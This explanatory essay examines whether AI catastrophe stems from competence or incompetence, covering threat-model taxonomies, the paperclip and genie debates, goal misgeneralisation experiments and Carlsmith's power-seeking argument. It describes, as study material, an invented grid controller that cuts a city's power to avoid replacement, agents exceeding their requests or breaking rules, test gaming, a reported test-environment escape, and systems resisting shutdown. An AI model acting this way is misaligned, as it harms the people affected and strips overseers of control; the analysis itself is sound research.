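# AI catastrophe from competence and from incompetence: which threat models need which, and what guards against each

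## What separates a catastrophe of competence from one of incompetence?

Writers on the dangers of artificial intelligence (AI) use "catastrophe" to mean harm on the scale of millions of deaths, the breakdown of political order or, at the extreme, human extinction. They disagree about what kind of AI system it would take to cause one. Many published accounts describe a highly capable system that pursues an unintended goal so well that nobody can stop it. In others, the system does not need that ability, but people trust it with something important and it does not understand what it is doing.

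Two invented cases show the difference on a small scale. In the first, an AI controller runs a company's electricity grid. On a hot afternoon, it sends extra current down a transmission line that is worn and overdue for repair, because nobody has told it about the wear. The line burns out and a city loses power. In the second, the controller has picked up an aim of its own during training, which is to stay in service. When the company plans to replace it, the controller cuts power to the same city, having worked out that the managers will cancel the replacement to get the power back.

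The controller that burned out the line lacked comprehension, meaning that it didn't have, or didn't use, a correct picture of the situation and of what its actions would cause. The blackmailing controller had that picture and acted on it. It was a goal-directed system, one that chooses and adjusts its actions to bring about some outcome, even when obstacles arise, and it was competent at achieving the outcome it pursued. Competence is the ability to bring about a result reliably in a given kind of task, so a controller can be excellent at balancing supply and demand and hopeless at judging the state of a cable.

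A competence-driven catastrophe happens because a system is good at pursuing something its developers did not intend, whereas an incompetence-driven one happens because a system with power or trust does not understand, or cannot reliably do, the task people gave it.

### Definitions in the literature

*Position* (Jha, Svarc and Bagiński, 2026), a paper for the International Conference on Machine Learning, draws this distinction most explicitly. It examines why researchers who use the word "alignment", a common name for the effort to make AI systems do what people want, often work at cross purposes. One reason is that they fear different things. The paper uses "harms from misdirected competence" for dangers from AI systems that are highly competent on some set of tasks, and "harms from incompetence" for dangers from systems that are incompetent on some set of tasks.

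On this account, fears of an AI takeover are always about competence, because they concern a system too capable for people to control. Harms to society can come from either competence or incompetence. Policing software that has learned shallow or biased associations from its training data does harm through incompetence, while a persuasive language model does harm by working well when a manipulator uses it. Jha and colleagues infer that guarding against one kind of harm can make the other worse.

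Both definitions classify threat models, which are accounts of where a danger comes from. They do not classify AI systems, and they classify actual events only roughly. Nearly every AI system is competent at some tasks and incompetent at others, so one disaster can satisfy both definitions. The phrase "some set of tasks" also does not specify which tasks count.

*The Problem With the Word 'Alignment'* (Grietzer, 2024), an essay for the AI Objectives Institute that drew on internal writings by Jha, made this distinction shortly before the terms competence and incompetence were used for it. The essay lists six problems that people call "the alignment problem". Two of them are avoiding takeover by AI agents and ensuring that AIs are good at solving problems as users or designers specify them, which the essay also calls task reliability. Grietzer uses the distinction to explain a disagreement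 in which many mainstream researchers regard steady gains in task reliability as alignment work, while researchers who worry about takeover dismiss the same gains as ordinary capabilities research labeled as safety. Grietzer asks both camps to say how they think progress on reliability affects the chance of a takeover.

*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025), which applies methods engineers use for nuclear plants and spacecraft, defines competence-based hazards as those that come from "succeeding at something we don't want", and incompetence-based hazards as those that come from seemingly trying and failing to do something we do want. The paper concedes that one could trace every failure to some flaw in specification or design, which would erase the distinction, but defends the distinction as useful in practice. AI systems advance unevenly, so the same system may plan very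 well but understand side effects very badly, and an assessor who looks for only one kind of hazard will miss the other. Incompetence is also easier to test for, because testers can measure how often a system fails at a known task, but nobody can list in advance all the unwanted things it might succeed at.

*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) makes that split under the name "competency", one of its seven dimensions for describing a risk. A risk is "competent" if it stems from what a model can do and "incompetent" if it stems from a model's failures. The paper rates six catastrophic risks, none of them as incompetent. It rates weapons of mass destruction, cyber attack and sudden loss of control as competent, and environmental damage and geopolitical conflict as variable. The rating for gradual loss of control, in which AI slowly displaces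 people throughout the economy, is "variable" in the text but "competent" in the summary table.

Chin's examples are not enough to conclude that failures do not cause catastrophes. Chin chose the three plainly competent risks because AI companies already test their models for the capabilities behind them, and choosing risks this way tends to favour dangers from ability. The "competent" label also covers cases where the system has no unwanted aim and simply does what a terrorist asks.

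### Whether the system knew

Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, puts the line in another place. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, set out four areas of risk, which they group by the kind of countermeasure each one needs:

- Misuse, where a user deliberately gets the system to cause harm against the developer's intent.
- Misalignment, where the system knowingly causes harm against the developer's intent.
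- Mistakes, where the system causes harm without knowing that its outputs would lead to it.
- Structural risks, where harm comes from the interaction of many people, organisations or AI systems, and changing one person's behaviour or one system's safety controls would not have prevented it.

The worn transmission line elaborates on Shah and colleagues' own example of a mistake, while the blackmailing controller would be misaligned. The difference is whether the system "knew", a word they use much more broadly than most people would. They look at whether the reason for the harm lay in the system and its training or in the outside world. An "intrinsic reason" is a factor that the system could in principle have predicted, even if it could never put it into words. A factor qualifies if researchers could train a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activations, to detect it.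 An "extrinsic reason" lies in surroundings the system had no information about. Their example is a joke about death that would normally be funny, told to a user who is at a funeral and has not mentioned it.

A lending model that marks down applicants from a minority group is misaligned in this sense, because the bias is in the model itself. A trading system is also misaligned if training has led it to "honestly believe" that its insider dealing is legitimate. Neither has to be hiding or plotting anything.

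Jha and colleagues count biased policing software as incompetence, while Shah and colleagues at DeepMind count biased lending software as misalignment. Both are cases of learned bias, but the classifications are compatible because they rest on different criteria. Jha and colleagues classify cases by whether the system was too capable or not capable enough, and Shah and colleagues by whether the fault lay inside or outside the system. A reader who treats "misalignment" as a synonym for "harm from competence" will therefore misclassify many cases.

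A system can also know something in the DeepMind sense without comprehending it. Suppose a probe could find a trace of the line's bad condition in the grid controller's activations, but the controller's decisions did not depend on it. The controller arguably knew by the standard of intrinsic reasons, but it did not comprehend, because comprehension includes using the picture one has.

The authors warn that their areas are "neither mutually exclusive nor exhaustive". For example, a misaligned system that recruited a criminal to smuggle out a copy of its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, would involve both misuse and misalignment. The authors also restrict mistakes to a short sequence of outputs, during which the surroundings stay roughly constant. A long build-up of small errors across a whole society would therefore count as structural, even if each error were a mistake.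 Their view that mistakes are much less likely than misuse or misalignment to do severe harm applies only to mistakes in this narrow sense.

### Capability, goals and understanding

Much confusion in this area comes from conflating what a system can do, whether it has goals, and whether it understands. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) describes a "competence-agency conflation", in which people infer a mind with purposes from broad, fluent performance. It also describes the reverse error, in which people infer that a model understands nothing because it merely predicts the next word. The paper rejects both inferences, arguing that current models show substantial functional understanding in bounded domains, such as multi-step reasoning, but lack a body, continuous learning and a stable internal state. It recommends asking which tasks a system can reliably perform and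 what kind of agency people are tacitly attributing to it.

These properties can occur separately. A program that forecasts tomorrow's electricity demand to within one per cent is highly capable but has no goal. A thermostat has the goal of maintaining a temperature, but very little skill and no understanding. The controller that burned out the line was capable and modestly goal-directed, since it kept adjusting the flow of current to match demand, but it lacked one fact about the world. The controller and the blackmailer both had goals, but the company would have rejected only the blackmailer's.

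*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) treats capability, autonomy, external access, persistence and strategic competence as separate variables. It notes that each could be scored from 0 to 1, but that the scores would be schematic and would not make the variables interchangeable or show how much weight each deserves. The list describes the blackmailer well, but it omits comprehension. In the case of the worn line, external access matters most, because a controller with no connection to the switches could not have burned anything out by misjudging the cable.

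In *'A Perfect and Beautiful Machine'*, a 2012 essay for the Atlantic, the philosopher Daniel Dennett gave ability without understanding its best-known name, "competence without comprehension". He credits the idea to both Charles Darwin and Alan Turing. Natural selection produces creatures that do clever things for reasons they do not grasp. *How humans became intelligent*, The Economist's review of a later book by Dennett, says that computers can perform complex calculations without understanding arithmetic.

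People rely on uncomprehending tools all the time, and that alone is no cause for alarm. In *The Singularity*, a short piece for the website Edge, Dennett (2015) argues that the real danger is "basically clueless machines being ceded authority far beyond their competence", rather than superintelligent machines taking over. The process is insidious because each step makes sense. It would be foolish to do long sums by hand when a calculator is available, or to navigate by paper map when a satellite system does it better. If a diagnostic system proves more reliable than any doctor, a doctor who overrules it risks a malpractice suit. But people tend to credit such tools with more understanding than they have, and so ask more of them than they were designed to do. Meanwhile, people lose the skills that might catch the errors.

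Dennett's blanket description of "artificial agents that can't think" is now hard to reconcile with the functional understanding that *Six misconceptions about large language models* attributes to current models. But his warning doesn't depend on that description, because what matters is how far a system's authority exceeds its competence at the particular job. A system that understands a great deal can still have authority over something it doesn't understand.

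### Would a better system have done less harm?

We can classify most cases by asking how the harm would have changed if the system had been better at the task it was given. The harm came from incompetence if it would have been smaller, and from competence if it would have been larger.

"Better" must mean more able at the work the task involves, with the system's aims unchanged. For a grid controller, that work includes forecasting demand, modelling the network and anticipating how people will respond. Without the condition about aims, the test would be useless, because a controller that blacks out a city has, in one plain sense, done its job badly, and every disaster would count as a failure of competence. Jha and colleagues describe a common use of "alignment" that has this effect, since it treats any system as misaligned to the extent that its outputs fall short of the maximally competent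 ones. The system's authority must also stay fixed. In practice people give better tools more to do, as Dennett's examples illustrate, so we cannot use the test to tell whether progress in AI lowers the total danger from mistakes.

Those conditions make the two grid cases easy to classify. A better controller might have reduced the harm by noticing that the worn line was running hotter than its load could explain and rerouting the current. A better blackmailer would have done more harm, because it would have chosen the hour when a blackout hurt most and foreseen the engineers' attempts to take back manual control.

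Cases in which an AI system invents something dangerous are harder to classify. Shah and colleagues imagine a system that is asked for a novel compound and designs one with destructive properties that the system did not predict. They compare it to ice-nine, the substance in a Kurt Vonnegut novel that freezes any water it touches. Their more realistic example is mirror life, hypothetical organisms made from mirror-image versions of the molecules in natural ones. Scientists have published warnings about mirror life, but without those warnings, an AI system doing biological research might have developed it without identifying the risk.

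Shah and colleagues class such cases as mistakes, which seems right by their definition, but the test gives a mixed answer because the task involves both design skill and foresight. A system with less design skill would never have produced the compound, so that skill made the harm possible. A system with more foresight would have seen what the compound does and raised the alarm. As systems improve, the danger could rise before it falls if design skill improves ahead of foresight, or it might never appear if foresight improves first. It therefore makes sense to apply the test to each skill separately and accept two answers.

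Biased lending can also result from either incompetence or competence. If a model misjudges applicants from a minority because its training data included few of them, predicting repayment more accurately would reduce the harm. But if a model is trained to reproduce the past decisions of prejudiced loan officers, getting better at that task makes it reproduce their prejudice more closely.

Making a system more capable does not cure every failure of understanding. Doctors and nurses often pass on important information by word of mouth, as Shah and colleagues point out, so a medical system that reads only the digital records may decide badly because it lacks that information. A more capable system might ask for it, but if it has no means of asking, the remedy is to give it the information. Such a case still belongs with incompetence, because the system acted on a mistaken understanding of the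 patient.

### Objections to sorting disasters by cause

In *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy* (2023), the AI researcher David Krueger criticises a related distinction. Krueger thinks most existential risk from AI ("x-risk", the risk of human extinction or something comparably final) is structural, like climate change, because many somewhat selfish people will each accept a little danger to everyone in return for a large personal benefit. Krueger argues that the word "accident" excuses developers who should have known better, since it suggests that nobody could have foreseen the harm, and that "misuse" suggests a supervillain, when almost nobody wants to destroy the world.

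Neither blackout in the grid cases involves a malicious user, so both would be accidents under the scheme that Krueger rejects. The distinction between competence and incompetence divides cases within that category, and it still holds if the category is rejected. But the complaint about blame applies to this distinction too. In the worn-line case, it is true that the controller made a mistake, but saying so draws attention away from the managers who connected it to the grid without giving it the maintenance records, perhaps because a competitor had already done the same.

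In the comments under Krueger's post, Rohin Shah, later the lead author of the DeepMind paper, pointed out that the Boeing 737 MAX disasters are "accidents" in ordinary speech and that people still blame Boeing for them. Steven Byrnes wanted to keep at least the distinction between an AI doing what its designers specifically intended and an AI doing what they never wanted. Krueger thought even that distinction was less clear than it looks. He argued that if two countries go to war with AI systems and the fighting wipes out humanity, no designer intended the outcome, and that intentions are perhaps best thought of as incomplete specifications. Byrnes agreed that some situations are unclear but regarded them as edge cases. In his view, a power-seeking system that kills everyone is clearly doing something its makers did not intend.

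Another commenter compared three kinds of gun death that call for different remedies: safety protocols when someone mistakes a real gun for a stage prop, legislation when a gunman attacks a school, and diplomacy when two states go to war. Krueger granted only that the distinction may be useful "in some very limited contexts". Choosing a countermeasure, the use that matters here, seems to be one of them. We can say what the system did, and whether more ability would have helped, without deciding who was at fault.

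Another objection is that disasters often result from the choices of several parties and don't express the values of any one of them. Suppose that a shopkeeper buys an AI system to plan the business's strategy. The shop thrives, but the system also gathers resources and influence for itself because it has the peculiar aim of making certain businesses succeed on paper. The shopkeeper suspects that such systems will control everything within a few centuries if everyone buys one, but buys it anyway, much as people who expect the worst of climate change still drive. Eventually the systems put all available resources into flourishing twenty-first-century shops, and nothing else of value is left. This looks like misalignment because the systems got what they were after, but it also looks like misuse because the shopkeepers chose it knowingly. For the legislators who left the choice to shopkeepers,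 it may have been an accident. The outcome depended on all three groups, which is common in an economy.

This is a strong objection to any scheme that classifies disasters by whose values won, but a weaker one to a test based on ability. A more able strategist would have gathered resources faster, so the system's part in the disaster was competence-driven, whoever else contributed. The test covers only the system's part, though, and not the shopkeeper's decision to buy. A law that changed that decision could have prevented the disaster without any change to the system.

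## Would a machine clever enough to be dangerous misunderstand its instructions?

In the most familiar story of AI catastrophe, someone tells a very powerful machine to make as many paperclips as possible, and it obeys literally, turning the whole world, people included, into paperclips. The story is hard to classify as a case of competence or incompetence. The machine seems to have misunderstood, since its owner never wanted this and a machine with a better grasp of the order would have stopped at a few boxes, but only an extraordinarily able machine could do it. Critics have argued for about twenty years that the story is therefore self-contradictory, while its defenders reply that it was never about misunderstanding.

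### Wishes granted literally

In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), the mathematician Norbert Wiener argued that a machine can produce things its makers did not put into it. He cited a checkers program that learned from its record of past games and, after 10 to 20 hours of play, could beat the person who had programmed it. He then imagined a learning machine in charge of a push-button war. It could not practise on real wars, so it would have to learn from a war game, and if the game's scoring differed from what the country really wanted, the machine might win on points while the country perished. In a smaller example, an owner who programs a bottle factory for maximum output could go bankrupt with a huge stock of unsaleable bottles before learning that production should have stopped six months earlier.

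Wiener compared these cases with folk tales in which magic grants exactly what people ask for. In "The Monkey's Paw", a father wishes for £200 and receives it as compensation after factory machinery kills his son. Wiener thought such failures happen because the person and the machine are foreign to each other, so the person's purpose is only partly conveyed, and because the machine works too fast for anyone to see the error and step in. He likened the owner to a patient with ataxia, who has sound muscles but falls over because he gets no signals about the position of his limbs. An owner with a working off switch may likewise not know when to use it. None of this requires a clever machine. The bottle factory works without any concept of an owner, and one that could foresee its owner's ruin and raise the alarm would do less harm.

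Eliezer Yudkowsky's *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (2007) imagines an "Outcome Pump", a time machine with no mind that keeps resetting time until a specified outcome occurs. A man in a wheelchair, whose mother is trapped in a burning building, shows the device her photograph and sets it to favour outcomes in which she is further from the building's centre. The gas main explodes and throws her body into the air. If he forbids explosions, she falls from a second-storey window and breaks her neck. Each restriction rules out one bad outcome and leaves countless others, because he cares about her life, her health, her state of mind, the family dog and a great deal else. Yudkowsky concludes that no wish is safe if it is "smaller than an entire human morality".

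The pump takes no instructions in English, so it can't misunderstand them. In a May 2024 note, Yudkowsky complained that people were citing the essay as proof that he had expected superintelligent machines to have trouble understanding human values. He says the essay was about how much one would have to get a machine to want.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) applied the idea to AI under the name "perverse instantiation", in which a system achieves the goal its makers gave it by a destructive route they did not foresee. A summary published by the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET) recounts his example of an AI with the goal of making people smile, which could paralyse everyone's facial muscles into a permanent smile. Bostrom anticipated the question of whether such a clever system would know what its makers meant. According to the reading-group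 notes *Superintelligence 12*, he answers that it would, but that its goal is to make people smile, not to do what the programmers had in mind.

### The case that the story refutes itself

That answer did not satisfy Richard Loosemore in *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip* (2014). The nanny is an AI whose makers tell it to maximise human happiness, so it puts everybody on an intravenous drip of dopamine, a brain chemical involved in pleasure. Loosemore had earlier called the reasoning behind such stories the "fallacy of dumb superintelligence". He found a version of his complaint in a 2006 exchange between Yudkowsky and Bill Hibbard about an AI that learns what happiness is from pictures of smiling faces and then fills the galaxy with microscopic smiley faces. Hibbard objected that this AI would have to be intelligent enough to control the galaxy but too unintelligent to tell a tiny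 smiley from a human face.

Set out in steps, the objection runs like this:

1. To carry out such a plan against human resistance, a system would need an excellent understanding of people and the world.
2. A system with that understanding would know that its makers did not mean this by their instruction.
3. A system that knew this would treat the plan as an error and drop it.
4. So any system able to ruin the world in this way would not do so.

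Loosemore focused most on the third step. He argued that the doom stories rely on a "doctrine of logical infallibility", by which a system never doubts its own conclusions. But a superintelligent system would know that many of its abstract concepts are vague, that its probabilities can be wrong and that it had to cut its searches short for lack of time. If the engineers told the nanny that the drip plan came from such a fault, the story would work only if the nanny answered that it didn't care. Loosemore thinks no coherent system could know it was fallible and behave that way. He expected it to notice the contradiction and redesign itself to weigh many loose considerations at once, as human brains do.

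Popular Science's *We're told to fear robots* (2018), an extract from a book by the psychologist Steven Pinker, puts more weight on the second step. Pinker considers balancing conflicting goals and working out what a speaker intends to be part of intelligence, so engineers would not have to remember to add them. He says a robot would respond to "Kill the light" by shooting it only in a television comedy. He also doubts that people gifted enough to build an all-powerful machine would give it control of the universe without testing it. This argument about the makers is weaker, given Dennett's account of how people cede authority to machines by steps that each look sensible.

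The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell (2019), in *We shouldn't be scared by 'Superintelligent AI'*, went further than either. She was answering an example from another computer scientist, Stuart Russell, of a climate-control system that has to restore carbon dioxide to preindustrial levels and decides to reduce the human population to zero. Mitchell believes that general intelligence cannot exist without common sense, values and social judgment. She thinks a machine's objectives would develop along with the rest of its intelligence, through life in human society, and that nobody could simply insert one. She admits she can't prove this.

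### Knowing without caring

The best-known reply is a 2013 essay by Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Yudkowsky also works. Its title, "The genie knows, but doesn't care", became a slogan. Matthew Barnett's essay *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023) quotes the central passage, in which Bensinger argues that programmers write the goal at the start, when they understand human values imperfectly. That imperfect goal still determines what the system does long after the system fully understands human values. Telling it to adopt the right values once it is clever enough doesn't help, because the programmers have to write that instruction too, and can get it wrong in the same way.

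As Barnett points out, Bensinger's genie cares a great deal about the objective it received and pursues it exactly, but doesn't care what its makers intended by it. The slogan is therefore not about rebellion, though it is easy to misread that way. Barnett also quotes a human parallel from a 2017 MIRI research agenda. People have learned that natural selection "intended" sex for reproduction, but this doesn't lead them to abhor contraception.

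Russell makes the same separation in an opinion piece for the New York Times, excerpted by The Lowdown Blog (2019). He argues that machines have no objectives of their own, so people supply them, and that the more intelligent a machine is, the more likely it is to complete its objective. Extra intelligence therefore makes matters worse if the objective is wrong. On this reading, the paperclip machine is clearly a case of catastrophe from competence.

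### Which step fails?

The first step of the objection is sound for a machine that has to defeat determined opposition. It does not cover Wiener's factory, which did its damage without understanding anyone, because nobody was watching it closely enough. The step also treats understanding as a single skill, when a system could be far ahead of humans at writing software but behind them at judging what people value. But the second step looks right for a machine that can manipulate a whole society, since it could hardly do that with a poor model of what people want.

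The dispute is about the third step. Every weakness on Loosemore's list concerns what the system believes or how it forms beliefs. The blackmailing grid controller, for example, aimed to stay in service. If someone showed it that it had misjudged how the managers would react to a blackout, it would correct the error, because a bad forecast might get it replaced. If someone told it that its developers never meant it to have that aim, it would learn a fact about its developers, but its aim would give it no reason to stop. *Is the Doctrine of Logical Infallibility Taken Seriously?*, an online reply to Loosemore, makes a similar point about the nanny. The AI that Yudkowsky has in mind need not be certain that it is right, and it updates its beliefs when people protest, but it goes ahead with the drip anyway.

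In his essay, Pinker argues that clever machines need not want to dominate anyone, because "being smart is not the same as wanting something". By his own reasoning, a clever machine also need not want to do what a speaker meant.

Still, Loosemore is right about a large class of designs. If a system's aim is to do whatever its makers mean by "happiness", their protests are evidence about that aim, and a cleverer system will use the evidence better. He and Yudkowsky disagreed over whether such a design would work as intended. Yudkowsky had warned that a system built to maximise its programmers' satisfaction with its code might find it easiest to rewire their brains. Loosemore asked why a system that is supposed to consult the programmers before it acts would rewire them without asking. Each has a point about a different design. Consultation rules out the rewiring if it is a condition that every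 plan must meet, but if satisfaction is a score to push as high as possible, rewiring raises it. Much therefore depends on how the instruction gets into the system. Bensinger had stressed that stage too, though Loosemore sees it as a reason to expect that competent engineers would avoid the trouble.

None of this refutes Mitchell's objection, because she denies that goals can be separated from abilities at all. Experiments can test her claim for artificial systems, though only on a small scale.

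### When the ability carries over and the goal does not

Bensinger pictured programmers writing a goal in code. Developers of modern AI systems mostly adjust a network's weights instead, until its behaviour scores well on the training examples, and any goal the system has results from that training. The modern form of the reply is goal misgeneralisation, in which a system keeps its abilities in a new situation but pursues a different goal from the one its developers trained it for.

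A model can behave in ways its developers did not intend even when they score everything correctly in training. Two settings of the weights can do equally well on all the training data but behave quite differently on anything new. Which one the developers get depends partly on luck, such as the random values the weights start from, and partly on what kinds of solution the network learns most readily. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) counts a failure as goal misgeneralisation when the model still has the abilities that the intended goal requires in the new situation, but its behaviour fits some other goal. The model counts as having an ability if a little extra tuning would bring it out. The definition does not require the model to contain a representation of a goal or to desire anything.

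The main example is an agent in a three-dimensional simulated world full of obstacles. Its task was to visit coloured spheres in an order that changed each episode. It learned by reinforcement learning, gaining points for each correct sphere and losing points for each wrong one. During training, an expert bot accompanied it and always took the correct route. The agent learned to follow the bot and usually got the order right on its first attempt.

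In one test, the researchers flipped the agent's view upside down. It got stuck near the top of the map and did nothing coherent, so its abilities had failed. In another, they replaced the expert with an "anti-expert" that always visited the spheres in a wrong order. The agent steered through the obstacles as skilfully as before and followed the bot from one wrong sphere to the next. It lost points each time, and although it could observe its running reward, it never switched to exploring for itself.

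The two failures also led to different scores. An agent that stands still or wanders at random in this world usually ends with 0 or 1, while the one that followed the anti-expert scored far below zero. Better navigation would have made that agent lose points faster, whereas the ability to cope with an inverted picture would have helped the agent that got stuck. The test from the grid cases therefore classes following the anti-expert as a failure from competence and getting stuck as a failure from incompetence, though both came from an unfamiliar situation.

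In another of the paper's experiments, the agent's growing skill caused the problem. The agent earned reward by chopping down trees, which grew back faster when more of them were standing, and it kept learning as it worked. While it was clumsy, chopping faster was always an improvement. Once it became skilled, it usually felled every tree and then earned almost nothing for a long time before it learned to leave some standing. When the researchers set the minimum regrowth rate to zero, the trees died out permanently.

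Goal misgeneralisation can be easy to fix. In one experiment, an agent learned a simple grid game in episodes of 25 steps, during which monsters were nearly always present and shields were worth collecting. In episodes of 200 steps, it destroyed the monsters early and then kept picking up shields it no longer needed when it could have been collecting apples, which earned it points. Training on episodes of 100 steps removed the problem because the agent then met situations without monsters. This fix works if developers anticipate the situation or make the training varied enough to include it.

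These results count against a simple version of Mitchell's view, because the agents gained the ability without the right goal. They count less against what she actually wrote, which was about general intelligence formed in human society. The sphere-visiting agent also had no concept of designers, so it could not have known what they meant and disregarded it.

A language model in the same paper comes closer. Shah's team gave Gopher, a DeepMind model, ten example dialogues in which the computer asks for the values of two unknowns and then evaluates an expression such as x + y − 3. When Gopher was next asked to evaluate 6 + 2, it replied "What's 6?", although the prompt told it to give the answer once it knew all the values. Gopher could do the sum, and went on to do it, but because every example had exactly two unknowns, it had learned to always ask something first. Real incidents are hard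 to diagnose because a wrong goal can look like a lack of ability from outside.

### What language models changed

By 2023 the better language models had settled part of the dispute. Barnett found that GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, generally did what he intended rather than what he literally said, and gave reasonable answers to ethical questions. He separates three questions that the old argument tended to conflate: whether a system understands human values, whether people can specify those values in a form a machine can use, and whether the system cares about them. In his view, MIRI never doubted that a system could understand human values, but expected it to be hard both to specify them and to make the system care about them. He cites a 2017 talk by Nate Soares, also of MIRI, in which Mickey Mouse's enchanted broom, which keeps pouring water into a full cauldron, served as a "pretty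 realistic" picture of AI. If people can ask a model whether an outcome is good and get an answer about as sound as an ordinary person's, they have a rough substitute for writing all their values down, though Barnett does not argue that GPT-4 cares about those values.

One of Yudkowsky's colleagues, whom Barnett quotes, concedes that neither of them had expected AI to handle language so well so early. This matters because Bensinger's argument depends on understanding arriving too late, after the goal is fixed. Language models could interpret everyday requests well before they could do anything like take over the world, so developers can use that understanding while they are still shaping what the model does. Companies can now try to train for Loosemore's preferred design, in which what the makers meant is part of the goal. They may still fail, because the training can reward something slightly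 different from what the makers meant, as it did with the spheres.

By 2026 the practical problem had moved to AI agents, systems that act through browsers, command lines and payment accounts. In *Why AI Needs a "Genie Coefficient"* (2026), Schneier and Raghavan propose measuring the gap between what an agent did and what a reasonable person would have taken the user's request to mean. They describe how Simon Willison, an AI researcher, asked Anthropic's Fable model to track down a stray scroll bar in a web application. It found the bug, but it also opened browsers, wrote its own screenshot tool, built a page to reproduce the fault and set up a local web server, none of which Willison had asked for. Nothing went wrong in that case, but the worry is that an equally persistent agent, asked to book a sold-out flight, might break into the airline's database and force a booking.

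Schneier and Raghavan distinguish two ways an AI agent can behave like a genie. A "Dionysus" genie, named after the god who granted King Midas his golden touch, gets the request wrong. Asked to reduce spam calls, it might change the user's phone number. A "golem" genie does exactly what the user asked but causes collateral damage. Told to buy a concert ticket, it might pose as millions of buyers and crowd everyone else out of the queue. A single task can go wrong in both ways. Neither category includes plain errors, such as fetching the wrong quarter's sales figures, or cases where an outsider has tricked the agent.

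To measure this, testers would plant a tempting misreading or an unauthorised shortcut in each task, and include some tasks that no agent could complete honestly. They would score each agent by its worst behaviour, weighting each failure by the harm it would cause. They would also run the same model in different harnesses, the ordinary software that gives a model its tools and controls how freely it may act, because behaviour depends on both the model and the harness. Agents would have to lose marks for stalling, refusing or asking too many questions, since otherwise an agent that did no useful work would get a perfect score.

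Parts of such a measure already existed. Schneier and Raghavan mention benchmarks for coding agents that game their tests and for unpredictable customer-support agents, but they said in July 2026 that nothing yet tied this work together. They also cite a finding that AI systems under pressure used tools they had been told not to use, which is hard to attribute to a misreading because the rule was explicit. A reader objected in the comments on their essay that testing has its own risks. That same week, OpenAI had disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, during a test of hacking skill run without their usual safeguards.

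In the clear cases, one genie does harm through incompetence and the other through competence. An agent that understood people better would change fewer phone numbers by mistake, but one that became better at getting tickets, with its aim unchanged, would crowd out more buyers. Some golem behaviour also comes from misunderstanding, as when the agent doesn't know that anyone else is in the queue, and better comprehension could help there. But a combined score could improve from one model to the next only because misreadings had become rare, even while the newer model forced its way past more obstacles. Schneier and Raghavan advise reporting the two separately as well as together, which would let someone buying the model see this.

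## Which published scenarios need a capable system that pursues a goal?

An agent that crowds other buyers out of a ticket queue does harm by being good at its job, but it could not take control of the world. In takeover scenarios, the system also works out that power over people would help it achieve its goal, and it is capable enough to take that power. The published scenarios differ on how capable the system must be, what goals it must have and how much it must understand about people.

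### Carlsmith's six premises

The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith, in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), gave the argument its most careful form while working for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. He considers systems with three properties:

- Advanced capability: the system outperforms the best humans at some tasks that bring real power, such as scientific research, hacking, military strategy or persuasion.
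- Agentic planning: it makes and carries out plans, in pursuit of objectives, using a model of the world.
- Strategic awareness: that model is good enough to predict fairly accurately what the system would gain from having more power over people and its surroundings.

Carlsmith calls these APS systems, for "advanced, planning, strategically aware". AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, plans its moves but doesn't model the world beyond the board, so it lacks strategic awareness. A language model that writes an excellent business plan on request is not planning in Carlsmith's sense unless it chooses its output to advance some objective. An APS system could predict what would happen if it tried to stop people from switching it off, about as well as a person could, and would use that prediction in its plans.

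The argument has six premises, and each probability assumes that the earlier premises are true.

| Premise | Carlsmith's probability (2021) | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| 1. By 2070, it becomes possible and affordable to build APS systems. | 65% | 65% |
| 2. People have strong incentives to build them. | 80% | 52% |
| 3. It is much harder to build APS systems that would not seek power in unintended ways once deployed than to build ones that would, but that still look attractive to deploy. | 40% | 21% |
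| 4. Some deployed systems seek power in ways that together do more than $1 trillion of damage. | 65% | 14% |
| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power. | 40% | 5% |
| 6. That loss is an existential catastrophe. | 95% | 5% |

Carlsmith would add a percentage point or two for takeovers that do not fit every premise. Low and high inputs gave him a range of about 1 to 40 per cent, and his central estimate moved between 1 and 10 per cent depending on his mood. He also warns that a long chain of premises can bias the answer, because people hesitate to give any single step a very high probability. In May 2022 he raised his overall estimate to more than 10 per cent. Rohin Shah, who put his own numbers into the argument before looking at Carlsmith's, reported 3 per cent in the Alignment Newsletter.

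In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Carlsmith (2025) gave a "double-digit" probability that the technology AI companies are building will destroy the entire future of the human species. He did not limit this probability to catastrophes by 2070 or to the six premises, so it is a different quantity.

The instrumental convergence hypothesis links a faulty objective to a grab for power. More money, computing power and time in operation usually help a system achieve more of its goal, whatever that goal is. A planner that can recognize this will tend to seek those things, even though its designers never meant it to. Carlsmith's example is an electricity grid controller with a faulty objective, which during certain storms supplies only town A when its designers wanted it to supply town B as well. This could seriously harm town B, but it does not threaten humanity's future. The controller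 becomes far more dangerous if it hacks into other computers to work out how to serve town A better, or resists the engineers who come to disconnect it.

Carlsmith cites an experiment in which OpenAI trained two teams of simulated agents to play hide-and-seek among movable blocks and ramps. The hiders earned reward only for staying out of sight, and the seekers only for seeing them. The hiders learned to barricade themselves in with blocks. The seekers learned to get in with a ramp, and the hiders then learned to lock the ramp away before the seekers could reach it. So agents can learn to compete for resources even when they earn no direct reward for controlling them. But the researchers were not trying to discourage this, as the makers of a commercial product presumably would, and Carlsmith is unsure how much planning the agents did.

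Some critics object that most people are intelligent and do not try to dominate anyone. Carlsmith replies that people have roughly equal abilities, face laws and have scruples, so seeking great power is rarely worth it. Most people would cross the street to pick up a billion-dollar check, even though few devote their lives to starting a billion-dollar company. He takes more seriously the possibility that training could produce systems that never consider power-seeking plans. He thinks this would be a "delicate dance" to arrange, because such a system would have to keep overlooking plans that its own model of the world would let it notice.

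### What the argument loses without comprehension

If AI systems never understand how power works, premise 1 of the argument is false, because APS systems have strategic awareness by definition. Partial understanding affects the premises differently.

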